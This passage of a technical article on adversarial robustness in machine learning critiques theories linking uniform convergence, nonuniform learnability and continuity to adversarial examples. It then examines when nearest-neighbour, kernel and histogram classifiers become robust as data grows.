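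| 29 | 0.0027 | 47.4% | 3.87 |

The share in the third column approaches one half as n grows. Barati and colleagues write that the two classifiers agree at most half of the time. This is not quite right, since they agree on 63.4 percent of the interval at n = 5.

The last column shows why the rule chooses an oscillating function when the straight line 2x − 1 is also available. With Chebyshev features, the line has a single coefficient of 1 and a margin of 1. Spreading the same total over (n + 1)/2 coefficients lowers the sum of squares to 2/(n + 1) and raises the margin to √((n + 1)/2). The rule therefore prefers the degree-29 classifier, whose margin is almost four times the line's. But this margin is measured in feature space, while the adversary moves x, and near the ends of the interval a tiny change in x greatly changes the high-degree features.

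### Does uniform convergence explain the difference?

A sequence of functions converges *pointwise* to a limit if, at each input, the error eventually stays below any chosen tolerance. It converges *uniformly* if, for each tolerance, there is a single index n after which the error stays below that tolerance at every input. Barati and colleagues propose that adversarial examples occur when a consistent rule on a nonuniformly learnable class does not guarantee uniform convergence. In their account, Bernstein polynomials guarantee uniform convergence, while Chebyshev polynomials guarantee only pointwise convergence.

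The argument uses "uniform convergence" in two senses. In learning theory, a class has the uniform convergence property if training error is close to standard risk for all of its *hypotheses* at once, as in the bound behind structural risk minimization. This property does not guarantee anything for all *inputs* at once. A classical theorem shows that Bernstein polynomials can approximate any continuous function uniformly over inputs, but they use the function's values at n + 1 equally spaced points. The classifier xⁿ − (1 − x)ⁿ is a different polynomial that uses only two values.

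Both sequences in the example converge pointwise, but neither converges uniformly. At any x strictly between 0 and 1, xⁿ and (1 − x)ⁿ both tend to 0, and so does the Bernstein score. At x = 0.9, for example, it falls from 0.59 at n = 5 to 0.05 at n = 29. The Chebyshev score also tends to 0 there, because its absolute value is at most 1/((n + 1) sin t). At x = 1, however, both scores equal 1 for every n. Since both are continuous, for every n each still exceeds one half at some input just below 1, which rules out uniform convergence. The Bernstein classifier is nevertheless as robust as possible, so uniform convergence is not necessary for robustness.

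Both sequences converge uniformly on intervals that stay away from the ends, so requiring only this does not separate them either. They differ in which side of zero they are on as they approach their limit. Zero is the decision threshold, so a limit of zero favors neither label. The Bernstein score always stays on the correct side, while the Chebyshev score crosses zero. Its first dip next to x = 1 stays about 0.22 deep for large n while moving ever closer to the training point.

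Rescaling the score shows the weakness of the explanation most directly. The Chebyshev score g_n has absolute value at most 1, so g_n/n converges uniformly to 0. Dividing by n doesn't change the score's sign, so the rescaled classifier makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples.

Like the scores, the predicted labels don't show a contrast between pointwise and uniform convergence, because the Bernstein labels are the same for every n and the Chebyshev labels don't converge even pointwise. At x = 0.75, for instance, the Chebyshev score keeps cycling through positive, negative and zero as n runs through the odd numbers.

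### A condition that is sufficient

Uniform convergence does guarantee robustness if the limit has a margin at every point the adversary can reach. Let the scores f_n converge uniformly to f, write the labels y as +1 and −1, and suppose that for some γ > 0

y · f(x′) ≥ γ for every x′ in U(x).

Once f_n differs from f by less than γ everywhere, y · f_n(x′) is positive for every x′ in U(x), so no perturbation in U(x) causes an error. If the margin varies between inputs and f_n is within ε of f everywhere, the robust risk of f_n is at most the probability that y · f(x′) ≤ ε for some x′ in U(x).

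For the two training points and a radius of 0.1, the line 2x − 1 has a margin of 0.8, so any score that differs from the line by less than 0.8 throughout both perturbation sets is robust. The degree-5 Chebyshev classifier differs by more than this at x = 0.9, where the line gives 0.8 and the classifier gives −0.18.

Consistency alone cannot supply this accuracy, because the perturbation sets may include places where no data lies.

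In regression, where the learner predicts a number and the size of the error matters, uniform accuracy is necessary as well. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, measure the largest gap between the true value at x and the estimate at a perturbed point x′. This gap cannot be smaller than the largest ordinary error, because the adversary can leave x unchanged. They also give a correction that replaces each estimate with the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates within the adversary's reach. The expected largest gap is then at most the expected largest ordinary error of the original estimate plus half the greatest variation of the true function within a perturbation set. A classifier does not need uniform accuracy to be robust, because only the sign of its score matters. This is why the Bernstein classifier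 can be robust even though its score converges to the threshold.

### Where the training points lie

In their second experiment, Barati and colleagues hold the degree of the Chebyshev classifier at 30 and add training points. Points below 1/2 are labelled minus and points above it plus. The points are either equally spaced or on a *Chebyshev grid*, which is equally spaced in the angle t and so is denser near both ends of the interval. About 6.4 percent of a large Chebyshev grid lies in the first hundredth of the interval. They expected the classifier to converge on either grid once there were more than 30 points. It did on the Chebyshev grid, but on the equally spaced grid it still had not converged with many more points.

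"Converge" cannot have its strict meaning here, because the labels jump at 1/2 and a polynomial is continuous. Its score is always at least 1 away from the correct label somewhere near the jump. The experiment can only show whether the oscillations away from the jump die out.

Numerical analysts have known of a similar contrast since 1901, when Runge tried to approximate the smooth function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] by polynomials through equally spaced points. The polynomials oscillated more and more near the ends as he raised the degree and the number of points together. Polynomials through Chebyshev points converge to the function. The degree-29 classifier from the first experiment suggests why the spacing matters. Its sign changes lie exactly at the interior points of a 31-point Chebyshev grid. With 31 equally spaced points, three of them fall between the last two points, where there are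 no training labels to reveal them.

The number of points needed to prevent such swings is known up to constants. *Optimal sampling rates for approximating analytic functions from pointwise samples* (Adcock, Platte and Shadrin, 2016) restates a theorem of Coppersmith and Rivlin about polynomials of degree N whose size is at most 1 at M + 1 equally spaced points. The largest size such a polynomial can reach between those points is at least a^(N²/M) and at most b^(N²/M), for constants a and b above 1. With degree 30, the exponent is 30 for M = 30 and falls to 1 only at M = 900. The number of equally spaced points must therefore grow like the square of the degree, whereas on a Chebyshev grid the degree times any fixed constant above 1 is enough. The expectation that about 30 equally spaced points would suffice was too low by a factor on the order of 30. These results explain the behaviour of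 a maximum-margin classifier only by analogy and do not give its exact sample size, because it is neither a least-squares fit nor an interpolant.

The same contrast appears with random training inputs. *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations* (Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan, 2011) shows that a least-squares fit with m coefficients is stable with high probability once n/log n exceeds a constant multiple of a number K(m). For polynomials, K(m) is m² if the inputs are uniform and 2m − 1 if they follow the Chebyshev density. A polynomial of degree 30 has 31 coefficients, so K is 961 for uniform inputs and 61 for Chebyshev inputs. K can be far larger for other distributions. It grows like 1/ε² even for straight lines if all inputs lie within ε of the centre of the interval, because a small error in the slope becomes a large error at the ends.

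Barati and colleagues connect this dependence on the input distribution with consistency. But polynomial classifiers of degree at most 30 are PAC learnable, so the standard risk of any rule that fits the sample falls at a rate that holds for every distribution. The distribution instead affects how well the data constrains the score at other inputs. The same PAC guarantee can therefore hold for two input distributions even though the rule is robust under one and fragile under the other.

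The paper generalizes the Chebyshev grid to *optimal training points* for any rule and class. When the rule is trained on a set X of inputs labeled by a hypothesis h, it returns a predictor ĥ_X. The optimal X minimizes the total size of the gradient of ĥ_X − h at the points of X, averaged over all h in the class. The paper then adds the boundary of the domain to X. The idea is to train at the peaks and troughs of the error, where the gradient is zero, because lowering the error there lowers its maximum.

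This definition is incomplete as a criterion for choosing a grid. Polynomial interpolation recovers any target of degree n exactly from n + 1 distinct noiseless points, so the error is zero everywhere. Equally spaced and Chebyshev grids therefore count as equally good, even though small errors in the labels do far more damage on an equally spaced grid.

The exact criterion also takes too much computation, so Barati and colleagues replace it with *hard training points*, which maximize the expected loss over a chosen distribution of hypotheses. The loss uses each hypothesis's own output instead of the true label. For the Chebyshev polynomials of degree 0 to 10, these points lie close to a Chebyshev grid. Leaving out the interval's two endpoints made the trained classifier considerably worse. When a single hypothesis replaces the distribution, finding these points is almost the same as an attacker's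 search for adversarial examples, except that the points need not be near natural inputs.

### What happens when the data grows

The first experiment is not by itself a test of consistency, because its degree grows while the training set stays at two points.

It becomes one if the degree is fixed at 5 and the inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, with the same labels as before. Once the sample contains both inputs, the rule returns g_5, and further copies never change it. The standard risk is then 0, but an adversary with radius 0.07 succeeds on every input. Because the rule fits every sample that a polynomial of degree 5 can separate, it is a PAC learner in the realizable case. Like the grid rule, it stays fully vulnerable even though its class contains a robust predictor, the line 2x − 1.

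Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021), in *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, analyse a related example in which new inputs keep arriving. They place n training points at equal distances on [−1, 1], all with label plus, and fit them exactly with many more than n sine and cosine features. Like the maximum-margin rule, their rule picks the smallest coefficients, with a weighting that favours the constant feature. If the weighting is strong, both standard and robust risk tend to 0. Over a wide range of weaker weightings, the standard risk still tends to 0, but for large n an adversary who can move inputs by 2/n succeeds at every input. Any fixed radius eventually exceeds 2/n, so the robust risk at that radius tends to 1.

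The cause is similar to that of the Chebyshev dips. The learned score is a positive constant plus a ripple that peaks at each training point and dips below zero right beside it. The lowest dip's depth is about 0.21 times the peak's height. Once the constant falls below roughly one sixth, the dips cross the threshold, and every input has one nearby. The dips are so narrow that they barely increase the standard risk.

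Experiments with Legendre polynomials, another standard set of polynomial features, gave the same pattern. With randomly placed training inputs, an adversary with radius 1/n fooled the classifier on about 63 percent of inputs, the share that lie within 1/n of a training point. The theorem covers regularly spaced inputs and a weighting that favours the true answer in advance, so it proves convergence on a particular task, not consistency for every distribution. It does show that a classifier can be vulnerable without label noise, high dimension or too small a hypothesis class, since the class here includes the constant classifier, which is perfectly robust.

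### From polynomials to neural networks

Barati and colleagues also tested hard training points on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Their networks had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs. They trained one network for 10 epochs on a third of the data. At each training step, they moved the current batch a few gradient steps towards harder points, as measured at the last hidden layer, and trained the network on both the original and altered batches. They trained a reference network for 10 epochs on all of the data without the altered batches.

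On unaltered test images, the first network was about as accurate as the reference, despite having a third of the data. Against an attack that takes a single gradient step of a given Euclidean length, it kept more of its accuracy than the reference as that length increased. Adversarial examples made for the first network also fooled the reference, but not vice versa.

This is evidence that training on hard points helps against a weak attack. The attack takes a single step, so it can miss errors that a longer search would find. The experiment included no comparison with ordinary adversarial training, which also trains on altered inputs. Nobody measured whether either network's scores converged uniformly, so the result does not test the proposed explanation. Barati and colleagues concede that their account does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs.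 They still conclude that adversarial examples would disappear if training guaranteed uniform convergence, and they later built on this idea in their 2022 theorem about nonuniform learners.

Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, proves a guarantee of this kind for regression. A form of adversarial training makes a network's largest error over the input cube tend to zero, at the best possible rate for smooth targets. Ordinary adversarial training fails to do this because it penalizes the network for departing from an observed value anywhere near the training input, even though the true function varies there. The corrected method first smooths the observed values, for example with a nearest-neighbour estimate, and then compares the network with the smoothed values at the perturbed points.

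The proof assumes that training finds the best network in the class and that the input density is bounded away from zero on the whole cube. The density assumption ensures that the training set eventually includes points near every input an adversary could choose. This assumption fails for photographs if each class occupies only a tiny part of the cube, as the volume estimates for the seed images suggest.

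## Does nonuniform learnability guarantee robustness?

Nonuniform learnability does not guarantee robustness. The ERM that breaks ties in favour of the grid classifier is a PAC learner, and therefore also a nonuniform learner, but it is not robust.

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati claimed in a 2022 preprint to have proved that every nonuniform learner is robust. The grid example refutes the claim under the usual definition of robustness, but they use a different one. A simpler example shows that it is also false under their definition.

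### The 2022 theorem and its proof

Write A(S) for the predictor that a rule A returns on a training set S, and A(S)(x) for the score it gives to an input x. The 2022 preprint counts A as robust if, for every ε > 0, there is a size N such that any two training sets S and S′ with more than N examples satisfy

sup over all x of |A(S)(x) − A(S′)(x)| ≤ ε.

In words, once there is enough data, using a different training set changes the score by at most ε at every input. The definition includes no adversary, perturbation set or true label. The idea is that an adversarial example is an input where the trained predictor still differs from the one the rule would return with unlimited data.

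The proof has four steps:

1. Take a nonuniform learner and a sequence of training sets S_1, S_2, and so on, each dense in the domain, that fill the whole domain in the limit.
2. The predictors f_n = A(S_n) converge to a limit uniformly on compact sets, which on a closed interval or cube means uniformly everywhere.
3. For any ε, f_m and f_n therefore differ by at most ε at every input once m and n are large enough.
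4. Suppose f_n has an adversarial example x outside its training set. Some later training set S_m contains x, so f_m is right there and differs from f_n by more than ε. This is a contradiction, so f_n has no adversarial examples.

The main error is in the second step, where uniform convergence is justified only by A being a nonuniform learner. Nonuniform learnability bounds only the standard risk, which is an average over inputs. For example, the risk of the grid classifiers g_n tends to zero, yet each g_n differs from the truth by 1 at every grid point.

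The training sets are also a problem. Learning guarantees apply to finite samples, and no finite set is dense in an interval. The last step needs an S_m that contains x, but even an infinite sequence of countable samples covers only countably many points, so for almost every x in [0, 1] no such S_m exists.

The last step also assumes that f_m classifies its training points correctly and that right and wrong scores are more than ε apart. But structural risk minimization often accepts training errors, and if a rule's scores shrink towards zero, a change in score far smaller than ε can reverse a prediction.

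### Why the definition does not capture robustness

A rule that ignores its data and always returns the grid classifier g meets the definition, since any two training sets give identical scores. It also nonuniformly learns the class whose only member is g, because its risk never exceeds g's. The theorem's conclusion holds for this rule, but the rule's robust risk is 1 when inputs are uniform and every true label is 0.

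Threshold learning shows the opposite failure. Suppose ERM places the cutoff halfway between the largest reading labelled minus and the smallest reading labelled plus, and its predictor outputs −1 or +1. If two samples give cutoffs of 0.499 and 0.502, the two predictors differ by 2 at a reading of 0.5. More data brings the cutoffs closer together, but with continuously distributed readings they almost never coincide, so the largest difference stays at 2. This rule is a PAC learner, and hence a nonuniform learner, but it is not robust in the 2022 sense, so it is a counterexample to the theorem under the theorem's own definitions.

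The threshold rule does well in the ordinary sense. If readings with different labels lie more than 2r apart, its cutoff ends up more than r from both groups, so an adversary with radius r cannot move a reading across it.

### What holds if convergence really is uniform

The argument does work for a narrower set of rules. Suppose a rule gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero, as the maximum-margin rule does when it can separate the data. Suppose also that it meets the 2022 definition for some ε below 1, at sample size N. Then any predictor it trains on more than N correctly labelled examples classifies every input correctly.

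To see this, pick any input x and add it to the training set with its true label. The new predictor's score at x is at least 1 on the correct side. Adding the example changed the score by at most ε, so the old score at x was at least 1 − ε on the correct side. This proof relies on the assumption that scores settle down everywhere at once, and doesn't need infinite training sets or learnability.

That assumption is very strong when scores are continuous, as they are for ordinary neural networks. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) point out in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* that continuous predictors cannot converge uniformly to a discontinuous labelling. The Chebyshev scores had this problem at 1/2. The narrower result has the same limitation, so for continuous scores its two assumptions can both hold only if a gap separates the labels and the supremum excludes inputs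 in the gap.

### Is L² nonuniformly learnable?

To apply their theory to neural networks, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati also needed a nonuniformly learnable class large enough to contain these networks. In their 2022 preprint, they chose L², the set of functions whose square has a finite integral. On a bounded domain, L² includes every bounded integrable function.

The proof starts from an *orthonormal basis*, a sequence of functions φ_0, φ_1, φ_2, … from which one can build every member of L² as a weighted sum, usually an infinite one. H_n contains the linear combinations of φ_0 to φ_n. The signs of these combinations form a class of VC dimension n + 1, so each H_n is PAC learnable and the union of all of them is nonuniformly learnable. These steps are correct, but the union leaves out every member of L² that requires an infinite sum.

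On [0, 1], if the basis consists of polynomials, the union is the class of polynomial classifiers. Cutting the interval at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on gives infinitely many pieces. The function that alternates between 1 and −1 on successive pieces is bounded, so it belongs to L². But it changes sign infinitely often, and a polynomial of degree n changes sign at most n times, so no polynomial classifier matches it.

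No other way of dividing up L² helps. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook outlines a proof that any class that can label some infinite set in every possible way is not nonuniformly learnable. L² is such a class, because we can choose a function's sign freely on each piece of the interval and still keep the function bounded.

Suppose L² were a union of classes H_1, H_2, ..., where each H_n has finite VC dimension d_n. Pick one point inside each piece, and reserve a separate block of d_n + 1 of these points for each H_n. Since the block has more than d_n points, it has a labelling that no function in H_n produces. Together, these labellings assign a sign to every point in the blocks. Some function in L² has these signs, but it cannot be in any H_n, which contradicts the assumption.

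The finite sums are *dense* in L², meaning that they come arbitrarily close in mean square to any function in L². Density is enough for consistency. If readings are uniform, a polynomial that has the right sign on every piece above 1/100 has a risk of at most 1 percent. If all readings lie below 1/100, the same polynomial may be useless, and the learner needs a higher degree and more data. Structural risk minimization over polynomials therefore converges to the best possible risk for every distribution on [0, 1], but the sample size it needs depends on the distribution. In their 2021 paper, Barati and colleagues put the fragile Chebyshev rule in this weaker category of merely consistent rules, so even by their own account, belonging to the category does not make a rule robust.

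The 2023 paper repeats the argument for functions with square-integrable second derivatives, but it still fails. A function in this class can have a small smooth bump on each piece of the interval, each pointing up or down independently, provided the bumps shrink fast enough. The class therefore has infinite VC dimension. Barati and colleagues also infer that any ERM algorithm would be sufficient for training on this class, but Sterkenburg's theorem rules out nonuniform learning by ERM on any class of infinite VC dimension.

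Even if L² were nonuniformly learnable, we would still have to explain why trained networks are fragile. The 2022 explanation is that the usual training rule is not a nonuniform learner. It idealizes a network as a continuum of neurons whose weights are set by the maximum-margin rule. If each neuron responds to only one input, this rule becomes Memorize, which is not a nonuniform learner. But neurons in real networks respond to many inputs, so the example is weak evidence about how those networks behave.

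### Why adversarial examples transfer

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool models with different designs. The 2022 preprint explains this using hypothesis classes it calls *normal*, in which predictors trained on enough data have close scores and close score gradients. An attack that follows the gradient takes nearly the same path on two such predictors, so an input that fools one is likely to fool the other.

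Similar scores do not guarantee similar gradients. If the scores of two predictors differ by sin(n²x)/n, for example, the gap is never larger than 1/n, but their slopes differ by as much as n. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati therefore used *holomorphic* functions, which are functions of complex variables that have a complex derivative. If two such functions of one variable differ by at most ε within distance ρ of a point, their derivatives at that point differ by at most ε/ρ.

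This is a sound reason to expect transfer between predictors that are close over a region of complex-valued inputs. But the proof that training makes them close repeats the mistake of treating a bound on average error as a bound at every input. Also, ordinary networks that use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, are not holomorphic because these units have a kink at zero.

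For rules that converge only pointwise, the preprint relies on a theorem by Krantz. If holomorphic functions converge pointwise, they converge uniformly on compact parts of some dense open subset of the domain. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati conclude that even a nonrobust rule is robust on a dense open set, and that this explains why vulnerable networks appear robust almost everywhere. However, a dense open set can cover very little of the domain. If we number the fractions between 0 and 1 and cover the k-th one with an open interval of length 0.01/2^k, the covered set is open and dense, but its total length is at most 0.01. A predictor that is robust only on that set could be vulnerable on 99 percent of uniformly distributed inputs.

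### Penalizing the Dirichlet energy

The most useful proposal in the 2022 preprint concerns training. The *Dirichlet energy* of a score f is the integral of its squared gradient over the domain,

E[f] = ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖² dx,

which is the average squared gradient if the domain has volume 1. The proposed rule still requires every training example to have a score of at least 1 on the correct side, but it minimizes E[f] instead of the sum of squared coefficients.

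In one dimension, this gives a real robustness guarantee. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|f(x) − f(x′)|² ≤ |x − x′| · E[f].

An adversary must change the score by at least 1 to bring a training example to the decision boundary, which requires moving the example by at least 1/E[f].

For the two training points at 0 and 1 from the polynomial example, the line 2x − 1 has energy 4, the lowest possible for any score with the required margins. The fragile Chebyshev classifier of degree 5 has energy 37.2. The new rule would therefore return the line whether we write the polynomials in Bernstein or Chebyshev features, because the energy depends only on the function. The rule guarantees that the adversary must move a training point by at least 0.25, and the true distance is 0.5.

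The rule also needs little extra computation. Let Σ be the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the integral of ∇φ_j · ∇φ_k. If this matrix is invertible, multiplying the feature vector by Σ^(−1/2) gives new features, which the preprint calls harmonic. With these features, the Dirichlet energy equals the sum of squared coefficients, which standard training software can penalize. This penalty discourages rapid oscillation. For instance, the energy of cos(kx) on [0, π] grows like k², so for the same coefficient, the penalty on cos(10x) is 100 times the penalty on cos x.

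The proof does not establish the general theorem that any rule which minimizes Dirichlet energy is robust. It assumes that lowering the total energy also makes the score vary as little as possible along every path, but the score can still change steeply in small regions when the total energy is low.

In three or more dimensions, this failure is severe. Suppose the score is −1 throughout a cube of side 1, except within distance ρ of each plus training point, where it rises steadily to reach 1 at the point. In three dimensions, each spike has a gradient of 2/ρ over a volume of 4πρ³/3, so its energy is 16πρ/3. With 100 spikes and ρ = 0.0001, the total is 0.17, while a score that rises evenly from −1 to 1 across the cube has energy 4. Narrower spikes lower the total further. If the learner may choose any function, minimizing the energy therefore pushes it towards Memorize, which predicts plus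 only right next to the plus training points. A limited set of smooth features prevents this, so any robustness is partly due to the choice of features.

### Experiments with the energy penalty

The first 2022 experiment used holomorphic functions on the unit disk. With ordinary features, the maximum-margin predictor crossed the decision boundary many more times than necessary along the edge of the disk, but the extra crossings disappeared when harmonic features were used.

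A second experiment reused the training points 0 and 1, with 30 features built from ReLU units. The harmonic version was again very robust, although it did not maximize the margin.

In the third experiment, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati trained two Chebyshev polynomial classifiers, one with orthonormal features and one with harmonic features, on part of the UCI digits dataset, which contains small images of handwritten digits. They then computed adversarial examples on a separate neural network, using a single gradient step of fixed Euclidean length, and tested both classifiers on them. The adversarial examples did less damage to the classifier with harmonic features.

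This supports the penalty only against transferred, single-step attacks. The preprint also leaves the full method for neural networks to future work. Its version for networks penalizes how the weights vary from neuron to neuron, not how the output varies with the input, so even the one-dimensional guarantee does not directly apply to networks.

### Is continuity the obstacle?

In 2023, Barati and colleagues examined continuity rather than the mode of convergence. They propose that networks trade accuracy for robustness because a continuous function may be unable to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They suggest training separate continuous classifiers for different regions and switching between them.

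For r-separated data, a continuous score can be perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Let the score of x be its distance to the nearest possible minus input, with its distance to the nearest possible plus input subtracted. This score is continuous, positive within r of every plus input, and negative within r of every minus input. Holes in the domain, which the 2023 paper treats as the main difficulty, make no difference. The paper's theorem about holes concerns the zeros of holomorphic functions, which cannot divide a connected region into two sides, just as a point cannot divide a plane.

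The experiments compared three classifiers built from low-frequency waves. Barati and colleagues trained the first on clean images and attacked it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the adversarial examples that a built-in detector recognized, which were about 41 percent of them on MNIST and 46 percent on Fashion-MNIST. They then trained a second classifier on these examples, with correct labels, and a third on both kinds of image. The test accuracies were:

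| Training images | MNIST, clean | MNIST, adversarial | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.0% | 0% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 30.2% | 90.0% | 36.1% | 75.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% |

The single classifier trained on both kinds was 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the specialist for each kind. Barati and colleagues attribute this gap to continuity. But a pair of specialists has twice as many adjustable parameters, and the comparison assumes that the switch always picks the right specialist.

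A continuous function could also have matched the pair exactly. If the two groups of images are some distance apart, one can take a weighted average of the two specialists' scores, giving each specialist more weight the closer an image is to its group. This average is continuous and equals the right specialist's score on each group. The gap therefore comes from the limits of these features and this training procedure.

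Barati and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks and found a statistically significant gap on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two similar datasets. As a control, they replaced the image labels with the output of a random network, which is continuous, and the gap was no longer significant. On one dataset, though, the control's test statistic was 2.43, just below the significance threshold of 2.54. The control also does not isolate continuity, because a random network's output may be easier for another network to imitate than image labels are.

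The method did not extend to the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, where the first classifier reached only 25 percent accuracy and the attack found no adversarial examples to train a second one on. Barati and colleagues acknowledge that the role of continuity remains open because they have not proved it, and that an attacker with access to both specialists and the switch could evade all three.

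## Which nearest-neighbour, kernel and histogram rules become robust with more data?

Some consistent rules become robust as the sample grows, but consistency does not guarantee this. If the classes are well separated, nearest-neighbour rules become robust, as do kernel rules whose weights fall quickly with distance. Histogram rules can fail to become robust on the same data. If the classes overlap, a nearest-neighbour rule needs many neighbours or a pruned training set to become robust.

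### Rules that vote

All of these rules predict by a weighted vote. For a query x, the rule gives each training input x_i a non-negative weight w_i(x), and the weights sum to 1. They may depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. With labels y_i of +1 or −1, the rule predicts +1 if Σ w_i(x)·y_i is positive and −1 otherwise.

- A *k-nearest-neighbour* rule gives weight 1/k to each of the k training inputs closest to x.
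- A *kernel* rule gives x_i a weight proportional to K(distance from x to x_i, divided by h). K is a decreasing function such as e^(−u²), and the bandwidth h sets how far the vote reaches.
- A *histogram* rule cuts the space into cells and gives equal weight to the training inputs that share a cell with x.

Stone proved in 1977 that a voting rule is consistent if it meets three conditions for every distribution, on average over the sample and a fresh input X. The first, *locality*, is that for every distance a > 0, the total weight on training inputs farther than a from X tends to zero as the sample size n grows. The second is that the largest weight on any single training input also tends to zero, so that label noise averages out. The third is that for any non-negative function f, the expected weighted average of f over the training inputs is at most a fixed constant times the expected value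 of f(X). This prevents a few unusual training inputs from dominating the votes at many fresh inputs. For k-nearest neighbours, locality requires k/n to tend to zero, and the second condition requires k to grow without limit.

### A consistent histogram rule with an empty cell

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that a consistent histogram rule can stay vulnerable even when the classes are separated. Suppose half the inputs are uniform on [0, 1/4) with label plus, and the other half are uniform on (1/2, 1] with label minus. The rule starts with one cell from 0 to 1 and keeps halving every cell that contains more than k training inputs, where k grows with the number of training inputs, n, but more slowly than n. Cells without training inputs get the default label, minus.

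After two rounds of halving, one of the cells is [0.25, 0.5). No input falls there, so the rule never splits this cell and always labels it minus. The standard risk still tends to zero, but an adversary with radius 0.1 can push every plus input above 0.15 into the empty cell. Those are 40 percent of the plus inputs and 20 percent of all inputs, so the robust accuracy stays at 0.8. Any cutoff between 0.35 and 0.4 would have a robust accuracy of 1.

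Changing the default to plus would not solve the problem, because the adversary could then push the minus inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 into the cell, which limits the robust accuracy to 0.9. Any single label has this problem because the cell borders both classes. The slack in the definition of r-consistency doesn't help much either, since the original rule's robust accuracy is still only 0.82 against an adversary with radius 0.09.

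More data can make a histogram rule less robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested one on two interleaved crescents of points with no label noise. As the sample grew, its robust accuracy at radius 0.1 approached 0.5, while the one-nearest-neighbour rule's approached 1. This is probably because the cells shrink as data accumulates, so more of the space right beside the crescent labelled plus falls in empty cells, which the rule labels minus by default.

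### Locality over a whole ball

Stone's locality condition covers only the query X itself, but an adversary can choose any point near X. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore strengthen the condition to cover a whole ball. For all distances 0 < a < b, they require that

E[ sup over x′ within a of X of Σ w_i(x′) · 1{x_i is farther than b from x′} ] → 0.

A voting rule that meets this condition on an r-separated distribution is r-consistent there. To see why, suppose X has label plus and the adversary moves it to x′, at most r − γ away. Any training input within r of x′ is less than 2r from X, so it also has label plus. If those training inputs hold more than half the weight, the vote at x′ is correct. Stone's other two conditions are unnecessary here because there is no label noise to average out.

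Nearest-neighbour rules meet the condition whenever k/n tends to zero, even if k is always 1. A ball of radius b − a around a typical X has some positive probability p, so it eventually contains about pn training inputs, which is more than k. These inputs all lie within b of every point x′ that the adversary can reach, so the k nearest neighbours of x′ also lie within b of it.

In the example where the histogram rule failed, the one-nearest-neighbour rule puts its cutoff halfway between the largest plus input and the smallest minus input in the sample. If the sample has an input between 0.2 and 0.25 and another between 0.5 and 0.55, this cutoff lies between 0.35 and 0.4. The chance that n examples miss at least one of these intervals is at most 0.9^n + 0.95^n, or about 0.6 percent for n = 100. So with 100 examples, the rule resists every attack of radius 0.1 with probability above 99 percent.

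The 1-nearest-neighbour rule is robust on its training inputs at any sample size. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) points out that it is fully robust on these inputs to perturbations smaller than half the distance between the classes. A training input that moves less than this is still closer to its original position than to any training input with the other label.

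### How fast a kernel must decay

A kernel rule is r-consistent on r-separated data if its bandwidth h tends to zero and, for every c > 1, K(cu)/K(u) tends to zero as u grows. The Gaussian kernel e^(−u²) meets the second condition, but kernels that decay like a power of the distance do not.

The difference matters most when one class is rare. Suppose 10 percent of inputs lie at −1 with label minus and 90 percent lie at 1 with label plus. An adversary moves a minus input a distance s towards the plus inputs. With the kernel 1/(1 + u²) and a small bandwidth, the minus votes have total weight proportional to 0.1/s² and the plus votes 0.9/(2 − s)², so the prediction changes once s exceeds 0.5. If only 1 percent of inputs are minus, the prediction changes once s exceeds about 0.18. A smaller bandwidth doesn't change these limits, because it scales both totals by the same factor.

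With the Gaussian kernel, the prediction changes at s = 1 − 0.55h² when 10 percent of inputs are minus. This threshold approaches the midpoint as h shrinks, however rare the minus class is, because a slightly closer training point eventually outweighs any fixed number of more distant ones. Both kernels classify the unperturbed inputs correctly once h is small.

### When the classes overlap

If inputs with different labels can be close together, no predictor may have a robust accuracy of 1. The rapidly oscillating distribution from the definition of r-consistency, on which a constant beats the most accurate classifier, is an extreme case. A milder case is a uniform input x on [0, 1] whose label is plus with probability x. The most accurate classifier here predicts plus above 1/2, but its advantage over a constant disappears as the adversary's radius increases:

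| Adversary's radius | Robust accuracy of the cutoff at 1/2 | Robust accuracy of a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 50% |

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, describe the best predictor for a given radius r. It is built from two sets of inputs, one for each label, that are at least 2r apart and chosen to maximize the probability that an input lies in the set for its own label. The predictor assigns each set's label to everything within r of that set. No classifier can do better, because the inputs where any classifier robustly predicts plus are at least 2r from those where it robustly predicts minus. In the table's example, the two sets at r = 0.1 are the inputs below 0.4 and those above 0.6. For radii above about 0.21, one of the sets is empty and the best predictor is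 a constant.

### Adversarial pruning

*Adversarial pruning* applies the same idea to a sample. It removes the fewest training points needed to leave any two points with different labels more than 2r apart, then trains an ordinary rule on the rest.

For example, let r = 0.1, with minus labels at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45 and plus labels at 0.15, 0.55 and 0.7. The plus point at 0.15 is too close to three minus points, so pruning removes it rather than all three of them. The points at 0.45 and 0.55 are also too close together, so one of them must be removed. Before pruning, the one-nearest-neighbour rule predicted plus between 0.125 and 0.175. After pruning, it has a single cutoff, at 0.425 if the point at 0.55 remains or at 0.575 if the point at 0.45 remains.

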